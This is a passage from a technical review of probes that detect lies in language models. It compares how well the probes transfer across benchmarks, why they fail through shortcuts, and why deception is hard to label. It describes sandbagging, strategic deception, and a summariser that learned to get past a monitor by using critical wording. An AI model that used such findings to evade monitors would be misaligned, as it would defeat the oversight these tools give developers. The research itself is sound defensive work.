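Liars' Bench also sets a threshold at which the probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca. At this threshold, the layer-40 probe catches none of Llama's 139 lies in the knowledge-report setting, despite its AUROC of 0.94, and flags practically none of the honest replies. The lies usually score higher than the honest replies, but both score too low to be flagged.

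Across the five settings that don't involve fine-tuning, the layer-40 probe catches an average of 28% of Llama's lies and flags 3% of the honest replies, compared with 1% on Alpaca. If ordinary traffic resembled Alpaca and one reply in 10,000 were a lie, a probe that caught 28% of lies and flagged 1% of honest replies would be correct in only about 0.3% of the cases it flagged.

Choosing a separate threshold for each setting from its honest replies raises the TPR only to 32% at an FPR of 1%, and to 66% at 10%. These figures are also uncertain, because the convincing game has only 100 honest replies from Llama, so its 1% threshold depends on a single reply.

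The layer-40 probe's AUROC of 0.94 on knowledge reports is probably due largely to wording. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. Classifying replies only by whether they deny knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.92. Al Zami and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only replies that read "I do not know the answer." The probe's AUROC fell to 0.78, not far above 0.73, the level that only 2.5% of randomly chosen directions exceed. On all denials, regardless of wording, it fell to 0.59.

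### Training on instructed deception alone

Goyal and colleagues wanted to know how much access an outside auditor needs to a model. For each of the four Liars' Bench models, they trained probes on up to 3,000 replies from the instructed-deception setting. They kept all replies about the same statement together in either the training set or the test set. They then scored the frozen probes on the convincing game and the two harm-pressure settings, where the benchmark had data for that model.

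These probes were small neural networks with roughly 1,200 to 30,000 parameters. With full access, they read activations from six layers, the words of the question and reply, and a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to its own reply. Their AUROC averaged 0.99 on instructed lies about unseen statements and 0.67 on the other kinds of lie. On Llama, the drop in AUROC ranged from 0.18 on the convincing game to 0.49 on harm-pressure choice, where the probe performed at chance. Mistral's probe scored 0.47 there.

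Training on more instructed lies made transfer slightly worse. Scores on the other kinds of lie held steady up to about 560 training replies and then declined, while scores on instructed lies kept rising. The average drop was less than 0.03, but an auditor who tested only on instructed lies would have seen an improvement. Giving the probes more access to the model could also lower their scores. On harm-pressure choice, AUROC was highest when the probes had the text and the reply's probabilities but no activations.

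Some of the 0.99 score doesn't depend on access to the model's internals. With 3,000 training replies, probes given only the text of the question and reply averaged between 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Instructed lies evidently differ in wording from honest replies, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a probe has detected anything like an intention to deceive.

### Changing the training data and the type of probe

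In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether other training data or more flexible probes would help. They added 1,000 examples from DolusChat to the benchmark's training data. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), DolusChat pairs truthful and dishonest replies to the same conversation. Its lies are fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The researchers read Mistral's activations at 20% and 66% of the network's depth and tested the probes on four Liars' Bench settings.

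An ordinary logistic-regression probe scored 0.76 on the convincing game at the shallower depth and 0.84 at the deeper one. It scored 0.40 and 0.56 on gender secret, 0.64 and 0.31 on harm-pressure choice, and 0.14 and 0.13 on knowledge reports. Five other designs, including one that lets pairs of activation entries interact and one that tries to separate truth from negation, did no better overall, and all six averaged between 0.41 and 0.48 across settings and depths.

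An Upper-Bound Probe trained within each setting averaged 0.93, so the activations contain information that separates the lies from the honest replies. Poor transfer explains only part of the gap between 0.93 and the logistic probe's 0.47, because the Upper-Bound Probe uses the activation after the question about deception, while the logistic probe uses activations from the reply itself.

At least some of the replies in these tests must have come from models other than the one being probed. Goyal and colleagues found no convincing-game replies from Mistral in the released data, and Moustafa and colleagues ran a second set of tests on Gemma-2-27B, which is not one of the benchmark's four models. In these cases, the activations show how Mistral or Gemma-2 processes another model's lie. This could be one reason why even the within-setting probe averaged only 0.77 on Gemma-2.

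Moustafa and colleagues report the TPR at a default probability threshold of 0.5 but give no FPR. It is still possible to work out a lower limit. Whenever a lie raises an alarm and an honest reply does not, the lie has the higher score. These pairs count towards AUROC, which must therefore be at least $\mathrm{TPR}\times(1-\mathrm{FPR})$, and so

$$\mathrm{FPR} \ge 1-\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}}{\mathrm{TPR}}$$

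On harm-pressure choice, the shallower logistic probe has a TPR of 96%, but its AUROC of 0.64 means it must also flag at least a third of the honest replies. The deeper probe catches 76% of the lies and must flag nearly 60% or more of the honest replies. On knowledge reports, the TPR is 1% for the shallower probe and zero for the deeper one.

### Matching the probe to the kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues kept the training statements fixed and varied the instructions before them. For their baseline, they built instruction pairs from about 200 factual statements for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. They left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe receives "The blue whale is the" without the rest of the sentence.

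Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 57 further pairs of instructions. Of these, 23 follow a published taxonomy of deception. Sixteen of the 23 name a kind of deception, such as bluff, concealment or forgery, and seven are controls for harmless behaviour such as joking. The other 34 pairs rephrase the contrast between honesty and dishonesty without naming any kind of lie.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the probes on ten sets of replies that Gemma itself wrote. The scenarios came from Liars' Bench, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. Probes trained and tested on the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The baseline averaged 0.689, ranging from 0.374 on a MASK set about known facts to 0.984 on the convincing game. Using the single pair that did best on a small validation sample raised the average to 0.721,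 and picking the best taxonomy-based pair separately for each set raised it to 0.797.

They conclude from this that deception takes too many forms for one probe, and that organisations should decide which kinds of lie worry them and deploy probes for those. The figure of 0.797 is too favourable, because they chose the winner for each set using the same data they used to score it. They acknowledge this and ran two further checks.

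In one check, they chose the best probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The differences between probes are therefore partly real, but choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the kind of lie it is meant to detect.

For the other check, they generated a synthetic test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe with the matching instruction beat the baseline on 12 of the sets but ranked among the top three on only eight. Several sets were easy for many probes, and six of the 16 probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, give closely correlated scores. Both results suggest that the probes share a general signal.

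Matching closes only about a third of the gap between the baseline and the probes trained on each test set. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test, the best match raises AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657, which is still poor.

Natarajan and colleagues justify their focus on instructions with a comparison of 2,000 probes, in which the choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of layer only 2.7%. Layer may matter far more for lies that their validation samples did not include, which could explain the large differences between layers on Liars' Bench. The samples came from three sets, two of which were the convincing game and instructed deception. On Llama, those are the two settings where moving from layer 20 to layer 40 changed the AUROC least.

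They also claim that matched probes substantially reduce false positives, and cite a rise in AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697 on the MASK set. AUROC alone cannot show this, because a probe with an AUROC of 0.697 might catch anywhere from none to 70% of the lies at a false positive rate of 1%. Their clearest evidence on false alarms is a single example, in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about known software faults in the 737 MAX. The baseline probe flags the answer as deceptive, but the probe trained on "overt lie" instructions does not.

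### Smaller models

An independent experimenter tested how well probes transfer between three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging. The tests used five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, three from the Llama family and two from the Gemma family. For each model, the experimenter trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, which gave 30 transfer scores.

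The probes had a mean AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from their training dataset, but only 0.468 on other datasets. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging did worst, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. In all five models, these probes usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Reversing the scores would have given AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but finding out that a probe needs reversing requires labelled examples from the new dataset.

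The experimenter cautions that these results do not show that the original findings on the 70-billion-parameter Llama are wrong. That model wrote all the replies, so the small models were not tested on their own, which may have affected the results. The difference in format may also have affected them, since the role-playing data consists of free conversation and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. Even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99 within the sandbagging data, which suggests that it had found some shortcut.

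### In-distribution and transferred scores

Each row of the table compares one study's scores on familiar data with its scores on other kinds of lie. The rows are not a ranking of methods, because the studies differ in their models, their test sets and how they calculate the score on familiar data.

| Study and model | Training data | AUROC on familiar data | Mean AUROC after transfer | An especially poor transfer | Error rates at a threshold |
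|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Zami and colleagues, Llama 70B | one of six datasets | 0.983 | 0.732 | 6 of 30 scores below 0.5 | none for this probe |
| Al Zami and colleagues, Llama 70B, layer 40 | instruction pairs | not reported | 0.778 | 0.34, insider trading | TPR 28%, FPR 3% |
| Goyal and colleagues, four models | instructed deception | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.47, harm-pressure choice (Mistral) | none |
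| Moustafa and colleagues, Mistral 24B | benchmark data and DolusChat | 0.93 (probe trained within each setting) | 0.47 | 0.13, knowledge report | TPR only |
| Natarajan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | instruction pairs | at least 0.993 on nine of ten sets | 0.689 | 0.374, MASK known facts | none |
| Independent tests, five models of 1B to 9B | one of three datasets | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.468 | 0.157, role-playing to sandbagging | none |

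Only the second row has both a TPR and an FPR. Goyal and colleagues, Natarajan and colleagues and the small-model tests give only AUROC, which isn't enough to calculate a false-alarm rate, a miss rate or a precision. A low AUROC does show that no threshold gives both a high TPR and a low FPR.

### No universal probe, or too little variety in training?

Probes may transfer poorly because different kinds of lie have no common pattern in the activations for a single probe to find. Natarajan and colleagues lean towards this explanation, as do Moustafa and colleagues, who suggest a set of specialised probes with a mechanism that chooses among them. The reversed rankings are the most striking evidence for it. A probe that had merely failed to learn about denials of knowledge should have an AUROC near 0.5. The scores were 0.12 on Llama and 0.13 on Mistral, so what the probe learned from other lies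 leads it to usually score these lies as less deceptive than honest answers.

The other explanation is that a common pattern exists, but a probe trained on one narrow kind of lie relies on features peculiar to that kind. Al Zami and colleagues provide the best test of this. Their probes averaged 0.732 when trained on one dataset and tested on the others, and 0.850 when trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth. Without the knowledge-report data, these averages were 0.758 and 0.915. The probes had never seen the kind of lie they were tested on, so most of this improvement must come from something that the kinds of lie share. Pooling datasets also adds examples, but Goyal and colleagues found that more examples of a single kind did not help.

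*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on "expectation-inverted" ones, where the prompt asks for dishonesty, so a true statement defies the request. A probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. This is weaker evidence for a universal probe, because the training data included every kind of lie in the test, but it does count against the claim that each kind needs its own probe.

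More varied training data does not always help, however. Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best choice in any setting. All of these lies came from DolusChat, so the mixture varied the form of the lie much more than the circumstances that led to it. The result is therefore weak evidence about mixtures that include, for example, lies under harm pressure.

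Al Zami and colleagues also looked for a general direction without using any labelled lies. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters and subtracted the average activation of one group from that of the other. On Llama, the resulting direction averaged 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.850 for the pooled probe. On Qwen, it averaged 0.453, below even the 0.559 of probes trained on a single kind of lie. The researchers had added ten characters after seeing an earlier version fail on knowledge reports, so the test on knowledge reports was not blind.

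The evidence rules out the standard instruction-pair probe as a universal lie detector, but it leaves open whether broader training could produce one. Testing this would require training probes on a pool of many more kinds of lie, leaving out each kind in turn, and doing so on several models. Knowledge reports would be the hardest case, because the same sentence can be a lie or an honest reply, so the probe would have to detect whether the model knows the answer.

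## Why transfer fails and which training data changes it

Training a probe means finding weights that separate the labelled examples, and those weights can use any feature that correlates with the label. An activation has thousands of entries, often more than there are training examples, so many different directions fit the same data. For a probe that detects lies, some of these directions track lying, while others track a word, tone or topic that happened to accompany the lies in the training set. A probe that relies on such a feature has learned a shortcut. The shortcut stops working when new lies lack the feature, and if honest replies have it instead, the probe does worse than chance.

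### A shortcut that reverses

Suppose a developer wants a probe to detect false statements and creates false training examples by adding "not" to true statements. Suppose also that falsehood moves the activation by 1 along one axis, and the word "not" moves it by 2 along another. The developer trains on the Paris sentences below. Subtracting the average activation of the true statements from that of the false ones gives the probe's weights, (1, 2).

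| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | false | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Berlin is the capital of France | false | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Berlin is not the capital of France | true | (0, 2) | 4 |

The probe ranks the Paris sentences correctly and the Berlin sentences backwards. If we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each entry of the activation, the probe's AUROC is 0.94 on sentences built like the Paris pair and 0.17 on sentences built like the Berlin pair. A probe that used only the falsehood axis would score 0.76 on both. A developer who compared the two probes only on held-out sentences of the Paris type would choose the wrong one. Training on both pairs makes "not" equally common in true and false statements, so the probe stops relying on it and the weights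 become (1, 0).

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a probe on Llama-3.3-70B trained on "expectation-inverted" data, in which true statements are labeled "lie". The probe had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. It had apparently learned from the training labels to score true statements as lies.

### Shortcuts found in real probes

Negation also causes errors outside toy examples. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found that published truth probes misclassified negated versions of the statements they were trained on. One precaution is to create false statements in several ways. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* used a language model to add "not" to some true claims, change a number in others and swap a name in the rest.

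Al Zami and colleagues list several more shortcuts from earlier work. Marks and Tegmark found probes that tracked how probable a text was, which is easy to confuse with truth because true sentences are usually more probable. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that their deception probe responded to scenarios that were merely about deception. Natarajan and colleagues report that other researchers found instruction-pair probes often flag fiction and role-play, as if the probes separated recalling facts from every other task. Topic shortcuts matter most for false alarms because ordinary users often write stories and ask about fraud.

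In instruction pairs, only the prompt differs between the classes, so a probe can separate them using anything the prompt changes, including the persona it sets up. When Natarajan and colleagues repeated their comparison of training choices on Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction explained 71.0% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 5.8%, and the set of facts used as replies 4.5%. They take the weak effect of the facts as a sign that the probes capture an intention to deceive, but a probe that only recognised the persona would produce the same pattern.

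The activations usually contain better features than the ones a probe learns to use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 for probes transferred to two insider-trading tests and a sandbagging test. Probes trained on each test's own data scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, despite being limited to 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

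### Four hypotheses tested on Gemma 3

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, looked for the cause of such failures in Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when prompted to be honest and once when prompted to give false answers. Two more datasets covered role-play that calls for deception and answers that contradict the model's estimated belief, drawn from the MASK benchmark. The probes read the activation at the last token of each reply. Probes trained and tested on the factual questions had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on all four models.

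Kumar fixed the predictions of four hypotheses before collecting data:

- Deception is a single direction. A probe trained on one dataset should then score at least 0.90 on the others, and extra dimensions should not help.
- Deception is a subspace of a few directions, with different kinds of deception using different ones.
- Deception is a conic hull. This also has several directions, but they are one-sided, so the opposite of a deceptive direction is not deceptive.
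- Probes measure entropy, meaning how uncertain the model is about its next token.

The results clearly contradicted the entropy hypothesis, which predicted a correlation above 0.8 between entropy and the probe's score. The largest of the 12 correlations was 0.454, and removing the part of the signal related to entropy lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

The single-direction hypothesis failed its transfer test, as none of the 24 scores below reaches 0.90.

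| Training data → test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Factual → MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → factual | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK → factual | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

Kumar concludes that kinds of deception grow further apart as models get larger. But the column averages are 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, so only the result for the largest model fits this conclusion.

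Each probe in the table reads the layer that worked best on its training data, which may not be the best layer for the test data. Kumar therefore retrained the probes of the two larger models at the best layer for each test dataset. Average AUROC fell slightly, from 0.711 to 0.663 on the 12B model and from 0.602 to 0.574 on the 27B model, so Kumar rules out layer mismatch as the main cause of poor transfer. The paper does not explain why the starting averages, 0.711 and 0.602, differ from the table's 0.58 and 0.42, which they should match. The check is also weakened by the factual questions, where almost every layer past the first 30% scores above 0.996. The choice of "best" layer for that dataset is therefore close to arbitrary, and another layer might transfer much better.

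Each of Kumar's linear probes uses a single direction, and they score 0.998 or more. Kumar's other argument against a single direction is that a probe limited to the first principal component scores only 0.61 to 0.80, while a probe given five components scores at least 0.91. This comparison shows only that the direction in which activations vary most is not the one that separates the classes.

Kumar found weak support for the subspace hypothesis and could not test the conic one, because no component of the differences between deceptive and honest activations stood out from a random baseline. Kumar made that baseline by randomly flipping the sign of the differences. If the flips applied to whole vectors, as is usual, they did not change the spread around zero, so the test was very unlikely to find a component whatever the activations contained.

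### Adding styles to the training data

Kumar also tested the factual-question probes on replies in eight styles. The prompts combined an honest or deceptive instruction with a line such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." Average AUROC fell to 0.652 on the 1B model, 0.759 on the 4B, 0.609 on the 12B and 0.485 on the 27B. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instruction more closely and so overwrite the features the probe relies on.

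For the 4B and 27B models, Kumar then added replies in four of the styles (pirate, formal academic, robotic and poetic) to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. They averaged 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model. Most of the 27B model's improvement from 0.485 came from switching from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained without the styled replies already scored 0.921 on the same four test styles. The new training data added 0.062. Styled examples would have been useful even without retraining, because a developer with only plain examples could not have seen that layer 34 was better.

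It is also doubtful that these probes detect deception. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" factual answers contain the correct answer. For example, the 4B model was told to lie about which mammal builds a lodge but answered "beaver". The true share may be higher, because the check looks for an exact string and counted an answer naming "World War II" as a lie when the reference answer was "WWII". Kumar kept these failed lies and scored them separately. The 27B probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on successful lies and 0.998 on failed ones, and the 4B result was similar. The probe evidently detects that the model has been told to lie, whether or not it does.

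Two other results fit this reading. A classifier given only the words of the replies scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, so the replies differ little in vocabulary. The probes already exceed 0.98 in the first fifth of the network. Style augmentation does not settle the question, because every deceptive prompt in the styled data contains the same instruction, "Deliberately give a false answer." Kumar acknowledges that the augmented probes may only have become better at recognising the prompt, and that a real test needs deception without a system prompt. An attempt to collect sandbagging data left at most one usable example per model. All the results come from one model family.

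### Training on the model's own replies

In the usual instruction pairs, the model processes a reply that researchers inserted rather than one it generated. Such text is called off-policy. Al Zami and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kirch and colleagues for the finding that probes perform worse when trained on off-policy text.

They also ran their own comparison of two middle-layer probes, one trained on inserted statements and the other on 3,285 of Llama's own replies. About half of those replies were lies, and the UK AI Security Institute had labelled them by whether the model believed them. Across five Liars' Bench settings, the average AUROC was 0.778 with inserted statements and 0.878 with Llama's own replies. On Gemma-3-27B, training on the model's own replies instead of inserted statements raised the average from 0.783 to 0.858 at the middle layer, but only from 0.761 to 0.770 three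 layers later.

The second probe was trained on several times as many examples, so who wrote the text may not be the only reason for the improvement. It also scored lower than the probe trained on inserted statements (0.686 versus 0.779) on the knowledge reports that all read "I do not know the answer."

### Pooling different kinds of falsehood

The toy example suggests mixing training sets in which a shortcut points in different directions. The clearest demonstration comes from the sycophantic lies in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, though no prompt tells it to lie. Probes trained on a single type of truth scored around 0.55 on these lies, while the pooled probe, whose training data included such lies, did well.

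The researchers then extracted directions from the pooled data one at a time, removing each before looking for the next. The first direction gave accuracies from 0.85 to 1.00 across all domains. After they removed the shared directions, the remaining ones worked almost only in the domain they came from. General and domain-specific directions therefore coexist, and a probe trained on one domain can mix them in any proportion. This weakens any argument, including Kumar's, that domains share no signal because a probe failed to transfer between them.

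Fine-tuning can also change what transfers. Probes for ordinary truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the version fine-tuned as a chat assistant. On Qwen models, a similar gap appeared only with stronger regularisation, which keeps probe weights small.

Pooling does help on kinds of lie missing from the training data. In leave-one-out tests by Al Zami and colleagues, it raised the score on Llama from 0.732 to 0.850. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which truth probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* itself recommends training on data that is as diverse as possible, without assuming that the probe will then catch new types of deception.

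### Predicting transfer from the weights

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how similar two probes' weights are, poorly predicts whether one probe will work on the other's data. On Llama-70B, it is near zero for most pairs of domains, including a pair where the transferred probe scores 0.99. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary along fewer than 100 or so, and differences between the weights in the remaining dimensions don't affect the scores.

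*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore proposes weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ holds the weights of the transferred probe, $w_B$ holds those of a probe trained on the target data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the target activations. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Al Zami and colleagues found a similar advantage on Liars' Bench, where the weighted cosine explained 82% and the ordinary cosine 19%.

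These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the formula's numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the target data, which makes the whole expression the correlation between those scores. If the target probe is almost perfect, its scores are nearly a substitute for the labels, and the correlation becomes a measure of how well the transferred probe performs. Al Zami and colleagues make this objection, and found that correlating the transferred probe's scores with the labels explained even more, 93%. Training the target probe also requires labelled lies from the target setting, and a developer who has those can measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine therefore helps explain a failure but can't be used to predict one before that labelled data is available.

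### Persona and knowledge directions

Another approach avoids labelled lies so that the probe cannot learn the quirks of a particular set. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) has a model play deceptive and honest characters and restricts probes to the main directions in which these personas differ. These probes transferred better than ordinary ones on two small Llama models. The advantage did not hold on Llama-70B, where Al Zami and colleagues measured an average of 0.639 for a probe using three persona components and 0.732 for an ordinary probe.

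A single direction from the average honest character to the average deceptive one can also rank lies below honest replies. With the published characters, it scored 0.148 on knowledge reports at layer 20, almost as bad as the instruction-pair probe. Al Zami and colleagues raised the score to 0.882 by adding some characters who deny knowledge they have and some honest counterparts. But a version built only from the new characters was detecting denial at the middle layer, where it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and practically none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge. Among replies with identical wording, none of the three main persona directions beat the best random directions on Llama.

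To separate knowledge from wording, they collected 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 about unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. They inserted the same denial after every question, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. The denial is false only after an answerable question, so the resulting "knowledge direction" should point towards lies about knowledge. The table shows how well this direction ranks lies above honest denials with matched wording. The last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceed.

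| Model | Knowledge direction | Instruction-pair probe | Random limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.779 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.766 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.543 | 0.584 |
| Gemma (34 lies) | 0.585 | 0.481 | 0.622 |

The gain over the ordinary probe is clear on Mistral but within the margin of error on Llama. Even on Mistral, the direction may not measure knowledge, because the lies and the honest denials are responses to different questions. The answerable and unanswerable questions used to build the direction also differ in other ways, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time.

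Combining the persona and knowledge directions gave an average AUROC of 0.906 across five settings on Llama, compared with 0.899 for the persona direction alone and 0.778 for the instruction-pair probe. But at thresholds that flag 1% of the honest replies in each setting, the combination detected 38% of the lies, compared with 47% for the persona direction alone.

Results were worse on Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition with fine-tuned and prompted liars. Al Zami and colleagues fixed their protocol before reading its test data. On the eight datasets they could use, the combination averaged 0.657, the persona direction 0.705 and the ordinary instruction-pair probe 0.784. Part of the advantage on Liars' Bench was therefore probably specific to that benchmark, because failures on it had guided the design of both directions.

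They also made the role-play more varied by increasing the number of questions put to the characters from 30 to 150. The average score fell from 0.899 to 0.881, mostly because of a drop on knowledge reports. Most of that drop came from questions to which an honest character truthfully answers "I don't know". Among identically worded denials, the score rose slightly, from 0.721 to 0.739, as expected if the honest denials had made the probe rely less on wording as a shortcut. Better training data can therefore lower the score on a benchmark that rewards the shortcut.

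### What each remedy fixed

| Change | AUROC before and after | Test data | Lies without an instruction or encouragement to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added styles, Gemma 3 27B | 0.921 → 0.983 | four unseen styles | none |
| Model's own replies, Llama | 0.778 → 0.878 | five Liars' Bench settings | harm-pressure settings |
| Model's own replies, Gemma | 0.783 → 0.858 | three Liars' Bench settings | none |
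| Pooling, tested kind left out, Llama | 0.732 → 0.850 | the five settings and instruction pairs | harm-pressure settings |
| Pooling, tested kind included, Llama | about 0.55 → high | sycophantic lies | all |
| Persona direction instead of a probe trained on one dataset | 0.732 → 0.916 on Llama, 0.559 → 0.453 on Qwen | Liars' Bench and instruction pairs | harm-pressure settings |
| Knowledge direction added to persona direction, Llama | 0.721 → 0.787 | identically worded denials | all |

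Some of the remedies therefore work on lies that no prompt requested, but these lies still come from test scenarios. None of the experiments in the table used traffic from real users. The closest substitute is Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Al Zami and colleagues found that, at thresholds that flagged 1% of the Alpaca replies, the persona direction flagged 3% of the honest replies in Liars' Bench, the combination 7% and the knowledge direction 23%.

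## Deception that nobody instructed, and the problem of labels

Measuring a detector's error rate requires correctly sorting the test replies into lies and honest answers. When nobody asked the model to lie, this requires judging what the model believed and what it was trying to do. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers cannot yet make such judgments reliably for the deception that matters most to safety. If so, researchers have no sound basis for a detector's error rates on that kind of deception.

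Their subject is strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. This definition excludes honest mistakes and other false statements made without intent to mislead. They also set aside flattery and similar habits, because developers can measure those in a model's behaviour and train them away, whereas a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever someone is measuring.

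### Reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs

A model can mislead someone by reflex, as an opossum does when it plays dead under threat, whatever the predator thinks. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. Smith and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and decided on the loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise.

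The model may have planned this concealment, or it may have learned a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it learned a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but the summaries look the same either way. To find out, an experimenter would have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes too.

Role-play makes labeling difficult for a different reason. In one scenario from MASK, the system prompt makes the model a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that it is, and describes the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK's procedure would label this reply dishonest. But a novelist who writes a lying character isn't lying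 to the reader, and Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone. They asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than prompts from real applications, although the question itself may have made them more likely to notice that the prompts were artificial.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini said that it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. By contrast, a request to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas, and an instruction to "pretend" to be Qwen had no such lasting effect. Gemini may have sincerely believed the prompt, in which case its statement was a mistake rather than a lie. Questioning the model doesn't settle this, because a model keeping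 up a lie would give the same answers as one that believes it.

These doubts also apply to Liars' Bench. In an early version of its harm-pressure setting, the supposed bioweapon builder demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A reply meant to deceive the user would be unlikely to include that explanation. The benchmark now uses less heavy-handed prompts, but Cooney and colleagues also report wrong labels in this setting. The below-chance AUROCs there do measure how a probe ranks the replies, but some of the replies labeled as lies may not have been lies.

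### Labelling false statements instead of intentions

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around the problem, and experiments published in 2026 have tried versions of all of them. One is to ignore intent and look for falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. These are much easier to produce than strategic deception, and a strategic deceiver will usually need to make some. However, a detector of falsehoods misses statements that are true but misleading. The original doubts also remain in a milder form. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may not believe that its answer is false, and it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood.

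*Telling FIBS*, from the research group FAR.AI, takes this route. Its researchers accept that a model believes a statement if any of three conditions holds:

- the text in front of the model clearly establishes the statement;
- the model reliably asserts the statement once the experimenter removes some source of pressure;
- the model could only have done well in training by absorbing the statement.

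The first condition is the easiest to apply, because anyone can check the label from the transcript without knowing which model is involved. The researchers' training set, FIBS, consists mainly of such cases. It has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and half contain a falsehood.

About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing dataset. For example, after a truthful or deceptive answer from MASK, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant says yes or no. "Yes" is false after a deceptive answer, and "no" is false after a truthful one. All four combinations appear, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting that the conversation contains a lie, or by associating "yes" or "no" with deception.

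The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on comparing them with the verdicts of another model, Claude Fable 5, which they had given a definition of falsehood similar to their own. This check can find careless labels but not a flaw in the definition. If Gemini's reply to the President was fiction, the dataset's label and Claude's verdict would probably both be "falsehood".

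### Beliefs that appear in the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Smith and colleagues accept that an openly stated plan to deceive in the chain of thought is generally enough to label a response deceptive. But if the chain of thought is the only evidence, any deception the model doesn't write out is labeled honest. A test set labeled this way cannot show whether a detector works on unstated deception, and more capable models may stop writing their plans down.

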